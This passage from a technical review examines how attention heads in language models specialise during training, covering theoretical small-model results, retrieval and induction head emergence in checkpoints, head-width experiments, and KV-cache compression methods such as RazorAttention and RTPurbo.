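Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive, because all the heads learn the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative. To check that the model's predictions changed along with its attention, they trained other transformers that could read only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The model therefore learned each group's matrix at about the same time as it learned to attend to that group.

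The group also tested exact symmetry in a simplified model without dropout. They drew the starting attention weights at random from between $-u$ and $u$ and set the value weights to zero. Smaller values of $u$ slowed learning. With $u = 0$, the heads stayed identical, and the model learned only the strongest pattern.

When the three groups mattered equally, the model learned one of them first by chance and the other two together, so training had two stages instead of three. When the farthest group mattered most, the heads learned it first, and the stages were easier to see than in the original order. So the order of learning follows importance, and a pattern isn't learned last just because it is far away. The stages also appeared with a different optimiser, two layers, and unlimited fresh training data.

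With less data, the model went through fewer stages. The main experiments used 9,000 training sequences. With 600 sequences, the model put its attention on the two strongest groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to memorise noise in the training set.

Yüksel and colleagues also analysed a simpler version of the task mathematically. They proved that $h$ identical heads all converge on the strongest pattern, each supplying $1/h$ of it. They then proved that, from a suitable starting point near that state, one head moves entirely to the next pattern. In both the simulations and the stripped-down transformer, the other heads cancelled the moving head's unwanted output, as head A does in the example above. The proofs treat each stage separately and assume that tokens are independent and patterns don't overlap.

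### A fast common phase and a slower split

In Yüksel and colleagues' task, a head only has to learn fixed positions. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task closer to retrieval, in which the target can be anywhere and heads have to find it by content. Each sequence consists of a few vectors of $D$ random numbers. One vector also contains a hidden signal, and the model has to return that vector. Each head scores every vector by how well it matches the head's single learned direction, then returns the softmax-weighted average of the vectors. The model's answer is the plain average of the heads' outputs.

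In one version, the signal is the sum of two parts. One part is the same in every sequence, while the other has a random sign, positive in half the sequences and negative in the rest. A single head can use the constant part, but using the changing part requires one head for each sign.

The heads learn the constant part first, and they do so together. In a simulation with two heads and $D$ = 10,000, this took about one unit of training time. The heads began to differ only at about ten units. The delay comes from the random starting weights, which match the changing part only very slightly, by about $1/\sqrt{D}$. If the match grows as $e^{C\tau}$ with training time $\tau$, it reaches a noticeable size at

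$$\tau \approx \frac{\ln \sqrt{D}}{C}.$$

The time to specialise is therefore of order $\log D$, so going from 10,000 to 100 million dimensions only doubles it. Learning the constant part takes on the order of $D$ sequences, and specialising takes on the order of $D \log D$.

If the signal has several changing parts, the heads learn the strongest first and parts of equal strength together. Standard softmax heads share the parts instead of taking one each. With three parts and eight heads, every head was involved in every part, and each learned a different combination of signs. In Yüksel and colleagues' result, by contrast, each head ended up with its own group of tokens. This difference affects what we can conclude from the theory about the number of retrieval heads.

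### Heads with nothing to find

Sagitova and colleagues also show why a head that has nothing to find can make the model's answer worse. Suppose the signal points in one of two opposite directions, and each of two heads has learned one of them. When the signal matches head A's direction, head A returns the right vector. Head B gives that vector a very low score, but its attention weights still have to add up to 1, so it returns a mix of the other vectors. Those vectors are pure noise, so half of the model's answer is noise.

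Giving each head a fixed output weight doesn't solve this, because B has to switch off for half of the sequences and stay on for the other half. An extra term in the softmax denominator, like the extra 1 that nearly removed the attention sink in a GPT-2 model, lets B's weights fall almost to zero, and the model can scale up its answer to make up for the missing head. Sagitova and colleagues proved that for signals with opposite directions, the error of standard softmax stays above a fixed level however strong the signal is. With the extra term, the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger.

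Language models use standard softmax, but they can switch heads off with attention sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that training settled on a sink across its runs of a task in which a head must sometimes add nothing. Surplus heads in a language model therefore needn't add noise. They may not add noise in other small models either, since Sagitova and colleagues point out that extra heads become harmless in the theory of in-context regression, where a model infers a numerical rule from examples in its prompt.

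### How much data specialisation needs

During training on fresh data, time and the number of examples seen increase together, so it is hard to tell which causes heads to specialise. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training the same kind of model to completion on datasets of different fixed sizes. They found that specialisation begins at a sharp threshold in the number of training sequences. Below it, the best solution uses the same attention pattern in both heads, while above it the heads differ in a way that improves the answers.

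A simplified calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let $\alpha$ be the number of sequences divided by $D$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty on large weights. Let $m$ measure how well the heads match a hidden part of the signal. When the penalty is strong and $m$ is small, the quantity that training minimises is approximately

$$\text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\, m^2 .$$

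Here $C$ measures how fast the prediction error falls as the heads begin to match the signal. If $\alpha C$ is less than $\lambda$, the penalty for any match exceeds the benefit from lower error, so the best value of $m$ is zero. Once $\alpha$ passes $\lambda/C$, the benefit is larger and the heads specialise. The same $C$ sets the time to specialise in Sagitova and colleagues' formula, so in this limit halving $C$ doubles both the data and the training time needed.

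When the signal has several parts of different strengths, each part has its own threshold. The heads recover the strongest part first, and each weaker part takes more data. Catteau and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Their derivation involves an unproven assumption, but their simulations matched the predictions closely.

Heads can also come to differ in ways that are not useful. With a weak penalty and too little data, the two heads match the real signal equally well but fit different random features of the training set. Different attention patterns alone therefore do not show that two heads divide the work.

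Catteau and colleagues then looked for a similar threshold in real text. They trained a small version of BERT with 32 heads on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, repeating the training from five different sets of random weights at each dataset size. They scored each model by how often the strongest attention in its best head connected a word with its grammatical parent, such as a subject with its verb. The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small datasets began to memorise them before any such head appeared.

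The experiment supports a threshold in the amount of data but provides less evidence about how heads divide the work. The score measures only the best head, so it can rise when one head learns grammar, whatever the other 31 do. The four most common grammatical relations also appeared at about the same dataset size, with no sign that weaker patterns arrived later. The threshold also depended partly on the learning rate.

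Catteau and colleagues tested the sequence more closely by repeating Yüksel and colleagues' task with datasets of different fixed sizes, training each model until it stopped improving. Models trained on the smallest datasets used one group of tokens, and those trained on larger ones used two, then three. The same order therefore appears whether training time or the amount of data increases.

### From small models to language models

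These results suggest why there are so few retrieval heads. Nearby tokens account for most of what a model can learn about the next token, so most heads learn local patterns. Information from far back helps less often, so the model learns to use it later and with only a few heads. This is an inference from small models, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

There is good evidence that nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took passages of up to 7,000 tokens and hid all but the last 32 tokens from a language model. They then revealed more until the model predicted the next token correctly, with a clear lead over the alternatives. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. This held for three models, even on government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters.

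The figure leaves out tokens that the model couldn't predict confidently with the full text. When Vakilian and colleagues measured how much text the model needs to reproduce its full set of next-token probabilities, more cases required a long context, especially under a strict standard. The share of tokens that need distant text also doesn't translate directly into a share of heads, because 20–25% is much larger than the few per cent of heads that pass most retrieval tests.

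In the small models, patterns also rank by their total effect on the error, which depends on how often a pattern helps and how much it helps each time. Suppose a long-range pattern lowers the loss by 5 at one token in 100, and a local pattern lowers it by 0.2 at every second token. The average gains per token are 0.05 and 0.1, so the local pattern is only twice as strong. No one seems to have measured these gains for the patterns that individual heads learn.

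Long texts also delay learning because a head that starts with even attention over $T$ tokens gives the right one a weight of only $1/T$, which makes the useful signal faint at first. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a single head that has to learn to attend to one token. The error stays almost flat for a period roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each token, and then drops suddenly. If the useful token appears $B$ times in the text, the flat period is $B$ times shorter. In two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, the period grew as $T^{0.8}$ and shrank as $B^{-0.8}$, so doubling the text length made the period about 1.7 times as long. A head should therefore learn to retrieve a name that recurs throughout a document more easily than a fact that appears once.

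This dilution affects a previous-token head too, since its target is one token among many. But a head can learn to read the previous token even at the start of a text, where there are few tokens to choose from. It can learn to read from 5,000 tokens back only at positions beyond 5,000, where the dilution is severe. Heads therefore probably learn local patterns earlier, even when a distant pattern would be equally useful.

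For real text, the best theoretical evidence of a common starting phase comes from Im, Oh and colleagues (2026). *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* calculates how the weights of an attention-only transformer change in the first steps of training on ordinary language. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s\eta$, the value matrices to $(s\eta)^2$ and the attention matrices to $(s\eta)^4$. Attention therefore develops last, as it does in the two-head example, and every layer learns the same thing at first.

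However, the first patterns the layers learn are only partly local. Im and colleagues found that the early weights record which tokens directly follow each other, but also which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the same text. A head that attends evenly to the whole text can already use its general topic. So a language model seems to learn first to combine adjacent words with a rough average of everything before them, and only later to retrieve precisely from far back.

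Observations of larger models partly fit this account. In their 2019 pruning study, Michel and colleagues found that heads were about equally important early in training but became unequal later. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads take on general roles before specialised ones. Luo and colleagues' models used full attention less as the local window grew, as we would expect if a wider window covers more of the useful text.

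One measurement complicates the idea that heads start out alike. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear formula can predict one head's keys from another's. In Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the formula explained less than 5% of the variation on average. After training, it explained about half for a typical pair. In OLMo-2-7B, the key matrices within each layer overlapped more and more throughout training. Based on the small models, we might have expected heads to become alike first and then move apart.

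The two results are compatible because they concern different properties of the heads. In the small models, the heads start alike in that they all spread their attention almost evenly, even though their random weights differ. Two trained heads can have similar keys and still attend to different tokens, because attention also depends on the queries. The value matrices in OLMo-2 stayed almost entirely separate, so heads that search similar information may still pass on different content. But the OLMo-2 measurement does show that real heads don't simply become more different as they specialise.

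The weakest part of the inference is the step from learning a pattern later to learning it with few heads. In Yüksel and colleagues' theory, heads leave the strongest pattern one at a time, and the rest stay on it. If this happened in a layer with 32 heads and five patterns, 28 heads would stay on the strongest pattern and the other four patterns would get one head each. This would resemble a language model with many local heads and a few retrieval heads, but the theory covers only cases with equal numbers of heads and patterns. Sagitova and colleagues' model has the same order of learning, but every head takes part in the weaker patterns as well.

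### Surplus heads and limited demand

Many heads may fail to retrieve because they never learned a useful function in training. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, removing heads that put most of their attention on the first token has a negligible effect on MMLU, and it interprets these heads as redundant. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tested a different attention rule, in which a head attends only to the latest earlier token whose key matches exactly. In a model with 576 heads, 56 never found a match and so did nothing.

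The number of surplus heads in ordinary models is hard to estimate. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares several ways to detect them, but it sets each threshold to count about 10% of heads as possibly inactive, so that figure is not an estimate. MMLU is also a poor test of whether a head is surplus, because its questions are short and a head that is inactive on them may still be needed for long documents.

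Surplus heads also can't explain the whole division, because many of the heads that don't retrieve do useful local work. In the 834-million-parameter model with the exact-match rule, most of the heads that found matches read mainly from short distances, and the long-range heads were more common in later layers. Ordinary transformers show a similar pattern, so the softmax is probably not what makes most heads local.

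Another explanation is that language models need only a few retrieval heads, since one head can search a long text and local heads can prepare the passages for it. Adding more retrieval heads would then bring little benefit, whatever order the model learned things in. For example, in Sagitova and colleagues' theory, a model with a modified softmax that normalises all the heads together reaches the lowest possible error once it has one head for each possible signal, so more heads don't help.

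This explanation and the one based on the order of learning can both be true, but they make different predictions. If demand sets the number of retrieval heads, a model that has to find more kinds of information should develop more of them. If the other heads stay local because they learned local patterns first, adding long texts late in training should change the roles of few heads. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) gives the second prediction some support, since further training on long texts mostly strengthened the existing retrieval heads. However, it compared only the top 30 heads, which can show whether the same heads still rank highest but not whether the total number grew.

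The demand for heads may also depend on the kind of pattern. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) finds that around the time a small language model learns a grammatical rule, its attention to context changes most in a few heads, and that these heads differ from rule to rule. If retrieval works the same way, its share of heads would depend on how many distinct kinds of search a text requires. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) raises the possibility that the width of each head matters as well as the number of heads.

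### What the small models leave out

The heads in Yüksel and colleagues' model learn fixed positions and never search by content. The heads in the other two models search by content, but token order doesn't matter there, so no token is nearer or farther than another. A retrieval head in a language model has to find matching content at a distance that varies from text to text, while other heads in the same layer learn from adjacent words. None of the three models combines these two kinds of learning.

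The sequences are also very short. Yüksel and colleagues used 20 tokens in their main experiments, and the examples from the other two models have at most ten. None of the three models uses RoPE, so they can't show whether having few slowly rotating dimensions limits the number of long-range heads. They also lack grouped-query attention, in which heads that share keys can't develop fully independently.

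Retrieval in language models often takes several layers. An induction head, for example, can't find a match until a head in an earlier layer has recorded which token precedes each one. Yüksel and colleagues tried two layers, but their task needs only one, so no head depended on another in this way. If a retrieval head depends on heads in earlier layers, it could develop late even when the pattern it uses is strong.

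These models predict which patterns heads learn first and, in some cases, how long the learning takes, but not what share of heads will end up retrieving from far back in the context. The 3 to 6% that Wu and colleagues measured with their copying test therefore still has no theoretical explanation.

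## When retrieval heads appear in real training runs and what sets their number

In Yüksel and colleagues' small transformers, heads learn the strongest pattern first and separate later. If language models train the same way, retrieval heads should appear after local ones. Checking this requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI released many for OLMo-2-7B, and Bayram counted the retrieval heads in 45 of them.

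### Retrieval heads in OLMo-2's checkpoints

The checkpoints run from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens, about 84 billion apart. For roughly the first 2 trillion tokens, around 100 of the model's 1,024 heads passed the quick copying test. The count then increased by a factor of about three and a half, to between 300 and 449. Bayram describes the rise as abrupt but does not claim a general law, because all the checkpoints come from a single training run.

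The same paper finds only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the released model, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If both counts are right, OLMo-2 lost more than 200 retrieval heads between the end of this stage and its release. Bayram does not discuss the gap.

Detector settings might account for it, but the paper gives too little detail to tell. Bayram reran the detection at each checkpoint but reports only the checkpoint spacing, not the text lengths or sample sizes, for this part of the study. A small sample would let more heads pass by chance. With 100 samples, a head needs 11 hits to average above 0.1, and with ten samples it needs only two. However, a looser test would probably have raised the early counts too, and those are close to the count for the released model.

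Another possibility is that scores rose slightly across the whole model. Bayram notes that most heads in OLMo-2 carry some retrieval signal, so a small rise could push hundreds of them over the threshold. The average size of the query weights fell as the count rose (a correlation of −0.75), so something was changing throughout the model. The second, shorter stage of training that OLMo-2 went through before release could have lowered the scores again.

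One checkpoint casts doubt on the high counts. At step 700,000 the count was 112, while at the surrounding checkpoints it was between 300 and 400. A model is unlikely to lose 200 retrieval heads and regain them within 170 billion tokens, so the count probably depends on something other than what the heads can do. Bayram reports no recall scores for the checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the extra heads helped the model retrieve anything.

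The late rise is therefore weak evidence that retrieval heads form late. About 100 heads, roughly as many as in the finished model, already passed at the first checkpoint, 2% of the way through this stage. Bayram concludes that the heads are absent at the start of training, which is plausible, but the study has no checkpoint early enough to show when the first 100 formed.

*Time Course MechInterp*, which studied how a model recalls facts, reports that the number of active heads grew steadily during training, from 113 to 423 (about 11% to 41% of the total). Individual heads often switched between inactive and specialised roles. The study concerns knowledge stored in the weights, so it can't confirm a rise in long-range retrieval.

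### When induction heads form

It is easier to tell when induction heads appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each. They also examined released models with up to 7 billion parameters. Like Olsson and colleagues, they scored each head's attention on repeated random sequences. The best head's score stayed low, then rose suddenly.

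The number of training updates before the rise, $U$, depends on the number of texts in each update, $B$, and their length in tokens, $C$. Each update reads $BC$ tokens, so the formula also gives the total number of tokens, $N$:

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, induction heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts per update cuts the number of updates needed by 23% but raises the number of tokens needed by 55%. Model size had no significant effect on when the heads appeared. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but part of that correlation arises because both counts include the factor $BC$, the number of tokens per update.

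OLMo-2 was trained on 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update. That is slightly beyond the range that Aoyama and colleagues tested, but under their formula its induction heads would form at about 1.1 billion tokens. Bayram's first checkpoint comes after almost 80 times as many tokens. Aoyama and colleagues decided against using the earlier OLMo models because the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, was probably also too late.

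An induction head is not necessarily a long-range retrieval head, and the test sequences had at most 50 tokens before the repeat. The result shows that models can learn to find a match by content very early in training, but not when they learn to do so across thousands of tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues also tested which properties of text make induction heads form. They define frequency as the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, such as a second *Mara* after *Mara Quill*. Reliability is how often the same continuation follows, here *Quill*. They trained 60 models on artificial 64-token texts with different values of the two. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't was roughly

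$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If repeats make up 1% of tokens, the same continuation has to follow about 89% of the time for a head to form. At 10% the requirement falls to 37%, and at 50% to 20%. Reliability matters more than frequency, so a rare pattern can still produce a head if it is reliable enough. This may help explain how models learn long-range retrieval even though predictions seldom need distant text. Repetition alone was not sufficient. When the researchers drew each token independently of the one before it, no head passed the attention test, even with frequency and reliability both set to 0.9.

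In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, longer texts made induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens. The result in updates seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer texts delay the learning of sparse attention. Longer natural texts supply more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer text.

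Attention sinks seem to form at a different time from induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models of about a billion parameters across ten checkpoints each and found that the two do not form in a single transition.

### The same heads after further training

Once a model has retrieval heads, it mostly keeps them through later training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained further on long texts, tuned for chat or expanded into a larger architecture. The retrieval scores of matching heads correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its later versions, but below 0.1 between different model families.

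The low correlation between families is weak evidence about whether they contain similar heads. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason for the fifth head in one model to match the fifth head in another. Two families could have the same kinds of retrieval heads in the same proportions and still show almost no correlation.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, published in April 2026, followed a much larger model through this kind of further training. Liang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent extended the context of Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens. At six points during this training, they ranked the model's 1,024 heads with the copying test, and they compared the top 30 at each point with the top 30 at the next.

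| Tokens of further training | Heads shared by both top-30 lists | Rank correlation over all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random lists of 30 heads would have about one in common. The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so small changes could add up. In the worst case, 13 of the original 30 heads dropped out, leaving 17 at the end.

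The surviving heads also became better at copying. Their average score rose during training, and more heads passed the threshold of 0.1. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports a similar but limited increase in another model, from 10 retrieval heads to 13 or 14. The count then levelled off while the model's performance on long texts continued to improve, so the later gains must have come from something the head count doesn't measure.

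This persistence doesn't rule out the demand-based explanation, because a model may already have enough heads for the kinds of search the new texts require. A head that crosses the threshold may also have been just below it before, in which case its role has hardly changed.

### Fewer, wider heads

The best evidence on what sets the number of retrieval heads comes from an October 2026 experiment that directly varied the total number of attention heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi trained models with the same number of parameters but either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. A head's width is the length of its query, key and value vectors.

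The models had 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. In both, three of every four layers had a 512-token window and the fourth had full attention. Only the full-attention layers differed between versions. In the smaller model, each of these layers had 16 heads of width 128, 8 of width 256 or 4 of width 512, so the total width was always 2,048. This kept the number of attention parameters, the computation and the size of the KV cache essentially the same.

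The group trained each model on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion more in texts of 262,144. They tested each model on the 13 RULER tasks at seven lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, and counted the full-attention heads with a copying score of at least 0.1. The smaller model has six full-attention layers, so its versions have 96, 48 or 24 heads that could qualify. The group trained each of these versions three times.

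| 0.6-billion-parameter model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-attention heads | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Retrieval heads in each run | 9, 6, 6 | 7, 9, 9 | 9, 4, 6 |
| Average number | 7.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Share of full-attention heads | 7.3% | 17.4% | 26.4% |
| RULER score in each run | 25.5, 40.1, 28.2 | 38.0, 37.1, 31.3 | 40.8, 47.3, 35.6 |
| Average RULER score | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |

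Cutting the number of heads from 96 to 24, and making each four times as wide, hardly changed the number that retrieve. The share of heads that retrieve therefore rose from 7% to 26%, and retrieval heads took up about 3.6 times as much of the model's attention capacity. The number of retrieval heads was also similar across head widths in the larger model.

The larger model scored 35.9 on RULER at width 128, 36.7 at width 256 and 50.9 at width 512. After fine-tuning on instructions and conversations, it scored 48.3, 51.8 and 58.5. Width made little difference to next-token prediction or to short tasks. The fine-tuned models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 on the short tasks.

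We would expect a nearly fixed number of retrieval heads if the task determines how many a model needs. The models learn from the same text, so they need the same kinds of search however many heads they have. If each head instead had a fixed chance of becoming a retrieval head, the share would stay at 7% and a model with 24 heads would have about two, but the lowest count in any of the three runs was four.

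The result doesn't show whether demand or the order of learning sets the number of retrieval heads, though. Yüksel and colleagues' theory, with one head for each weaker pattern, also gives a number that doesn't depend on the total number of heads. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the heads the same and vary how many kinds of search the training text requires.

A fixed number of retrieval heads also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the share of these heads is similar in models of quite different sizes. Tokui and colleagues held parameter count and training data constant, but Wu and colleagues' models differed in parameter count and, between families, in training data, so the larger ones may have learned more kinds of search.

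Three runs per width are too few to show that the number is exactly constant. Counts at the same width differed by up to five heads, so the true average at width 512 could be a few heads higher or lower than at width 128. The rise in share is clearer, because the lowest share at width 512 (4 of 24, or 17%) is well above the highest at width 128 (9 of 96, or 9%). The RULER scores overlap, since one run at width 128 scored higher than one at width 512. Each version of the larger model had only one run.

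Width may not be the only reason for the better scores either. The full-attention heads applied RoPE to 64 dimensions regardless of width, and even the slowest pair of these dimensions completed a rotation about every 540 tokens. The experiments on slow dimensions showed that matching distant tokens by content needs dimensions that barely rotate. A head of width 128 had 64 unrotated dimensions and a head of width 512 had 448, so wider heads also had far more dimensions suited to this matching.

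Two further versions of the smaller model suggest that matching queries to keys is the bottleneck, since it seems to benefit more from extra width than copying values does. The version with wide queries and keys but narrow values scored 37.8 on RULER. The version with narrow queries and keys but wide values scored 31.3, no better than the model with heads of width 128 throughout.

The experiment also helps explain why the same heads persist. In all three versions of the smaller model, nearly all the retrieval heads present before the long-text training remained afterwards. The group then repeated that training with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The average numbers of retrieval heads were 7.0, 8.0 and 5.7, almost the same as with full training, and most were the same heads. So heads can pass the copying test after long-text training without any change to these matrices,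 because the rest of the model changes their inputs.

### Whether idle heads are wasted capacity

If a model needs only a few retrieval heads, many of the others may be unused capacity. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) tried to make such heads useful in BLOOM-1b7, an open model with 384 heads. On a test prompt, 139 of the 384 gave more than half of their attention to the first token, and Schallon calls these heads collapsed.

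Schallon replaced the query, key and value weights of the collapsed heads with random numbers and set their output weights to zero so that the heads would not disturb the model at first. Schallon then trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 heads were classed as healthy, up from 242. Training the collapsed heads without first resetting their weights revived none of them.

"Healthy" here means only that a head directs attention away from the first token, and the evidence that the revived heads are useful is weak. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 separate prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76. In another version, trained on general web text, perplexity on held-out web text fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but on the same 12 prompts it rose to 29.6. This looks like adaptation to the training text, which any additional training can produce. When Schallon also reset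 18 heads in another position, 14 of them healthy, training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70, so the gain doesn't depend on reviving idle heads.

The experiment also did not test retrieval. The training sequences had 512 tokens, and Schallon repaired only one model. BLOOM uses ALiBi instead of RoPE. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, at a different rate for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest penalties, but most collapsed heads are in the second half of each layer, where the penalties are weaker. According to the slopes listed in the paper, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is 70.7 for the first head in a layer and 0.39 for the last.

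A likelier explanation is that only heads with a weak penalty can reach the first token from far away and use it as a sink. These heads are also the best able to read distant text, so some may be retrieval heads with nothing to retrieve in the test prompt. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports the same of induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* describes earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that was active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text, where removing it made no difference to the loss.

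A head that is idle on one prompt is therefore not necessarily wasted. The width experiment gives better evidence of spare capacity, because models with a quarter as many full-attention heads retrieved at least as well on average. This suggests that widening a model's few retrieval heads helps more than adding heads.

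## Giving most heads a short window

If most attention heads use nearby text, restricting those heads to recent tokens should do little harm to a model's performance. It would also save memory, because a head with a short window needs a much smaller KV cache. In several models, about 85% of heads can switch to a short window with almost no loss in average scores. Scores can fall more on questions that require combining several facts. The amount of memory saved depends on how the model groups its heads.

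### How much memory a window saves

In Llama-3.1-8B, every four query heads share one cache, so its 1,024 query heads use 256 caches. For each token, a cache holds a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that takes $2 \times 128 \times 2 = 512$ bytes. With 131,072 tokens, each cache takes 64 MiB and all 256 take 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights.

A cache limited to 4,096 tokens takes 2 MiB. If a quarter of the caches keep everything and the rest keep 4,096 tokens, the total is

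$$64 \times 64\ \text{MiB} + 192 \times 2\ \text{MiB} = 4{,}480\ \text{MiB} \approx 4.4\ \text{GiB}.$$

The full caches account for 4 GiB of this, so the number of full caches matters far more than the length of the window. Doubling the window would add less than 0.4 GiB.

As with DuoAttention's gates, a group must keep its full cache if even one of its heads is a retrieval head. If 15% of query heads are retrieval heads and they are distributed at random, the chance that a group of four contains at least one retrieval head is $1 - 0.85^4 \approx 0.48$.

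| Which caches stay full | Number | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 256 | 16 GiB |
| A quarter | 64 | 4.4 GiB |
| 15% of query heads retrieve, filling whole groups | 38 | 2.8 GiB |
| 15% of query heads retrieve, scattered at random | 122 | 7.9 GiB |

Retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, so a real model probably falls between the last two rows.

### The procedure

Most systems that split heads this way follow similar steps:

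1. Score every head for retrieval.
2. Choose the share of heads that keep the full cache, and keep a group's cache whole if any head in it qualifies.
3. Limit the other heads to a window of recent tokens plus the first few tokens, so that they can still use the attention sink.
4. Either leave the weights alone or retrain the model briefly to match its original outputs.
5. Test the result on tasks that need several pieces of evidence, as well as on single needles.

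DuoAttention replaces the scores with trained gates, and All-or-Here Attention lets each head switch from token to token.

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) reports that compressing a model's cache can make its written reasoning invalid or incomplete even when the final answer is correct. Final-answer accuracy can therefore miss this damage, but it is a better measure on retrieval tasks, where the answer depends on exact evidence.

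### RazorAttention

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) splits the heads without retraining the model. It feeds the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times and measures how much attention each head gives to the earlier copy of the current token and to the token after that copy. The top 14% of heads by attention to the following token and the top 1% by attention to the copy itself keep the full cache.

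The other heads keep the first four tokens and the latest 4,000, or the latest fifth of the text if that is longer. For a long text, the model therefore stores $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ of the original cache. The windowed heads also get one "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of those that the system dropped:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{m \in D} k_m, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{m \in D} v_m .$$

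Here $D$ is the set of dropped tokens and $N_d$ is their number. The softmax counts the compensation token $N_d$ times. This token gives a head a rough average of the distant text, but the head can't pick out a single word from it. Without the compensation token, needle scores fell clearly even though the retrieval heads kept every token, so some of the windowed heads were not purely local.

A control with random heads supports giving the full cache to the retrieval heads in particular. On one set of document questions, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.9 with full caches and 40.8 when every head had only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache to the retrieval heads raised the score to 45.5, while restoring it to random heads gave a score of 40.7.

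The same model's needle score was 69.5 with 6% of heads protected, 78.4 with 9%, 84.6 with 12% and 86.6 with 15%, compared with 87.1 for the original model. Each additional group of heads helped less than the one before, so the 15% share does not mark a sharp boundary between two kinds of head.

### RTPurbo

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues combined a similar split with brief retraining in their system, RTPurbo. They applied it to Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 1,536 query heads. The 210 heads that attended most to an earlier copy of a needle keep the full cache. Zhou and colleagues round this 14% share to 15%. The other heads read only the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

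The retrieval heads attend to the full context while the model processes the prompt. During generation, they attend only to tokens selected by a small trained index, which picks enough tokens to cover about 90% of their attention. After training the index, the group trained the whole model for about 600 steps to reproduce the original model's ten highest next-token scores. The table compares the result with the original model and with RazorAttention, also set to 15% retrieval heads.

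| Test | Full attention | RTPurbo | RazorAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench, average | 53.8 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| LongBench, HotpotQA | 54.6 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| LongBench, MuSiQue | 38.3 | 35.3 | 29.2 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens, average | 89.7 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RULER at 64,000 tokens, average | 86.2 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Single needles at 64,000 tokens | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Variable tracking at 64,000 tokens | 96.8 | 94.6 | 91.5 |

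The group also converted a reasoning version of the model, which writes up to 32,000 tokens per problem in the AIME mathematics competition. The converted model solved 86.7% of the problems from both 2024 and 2025, the same as the original.

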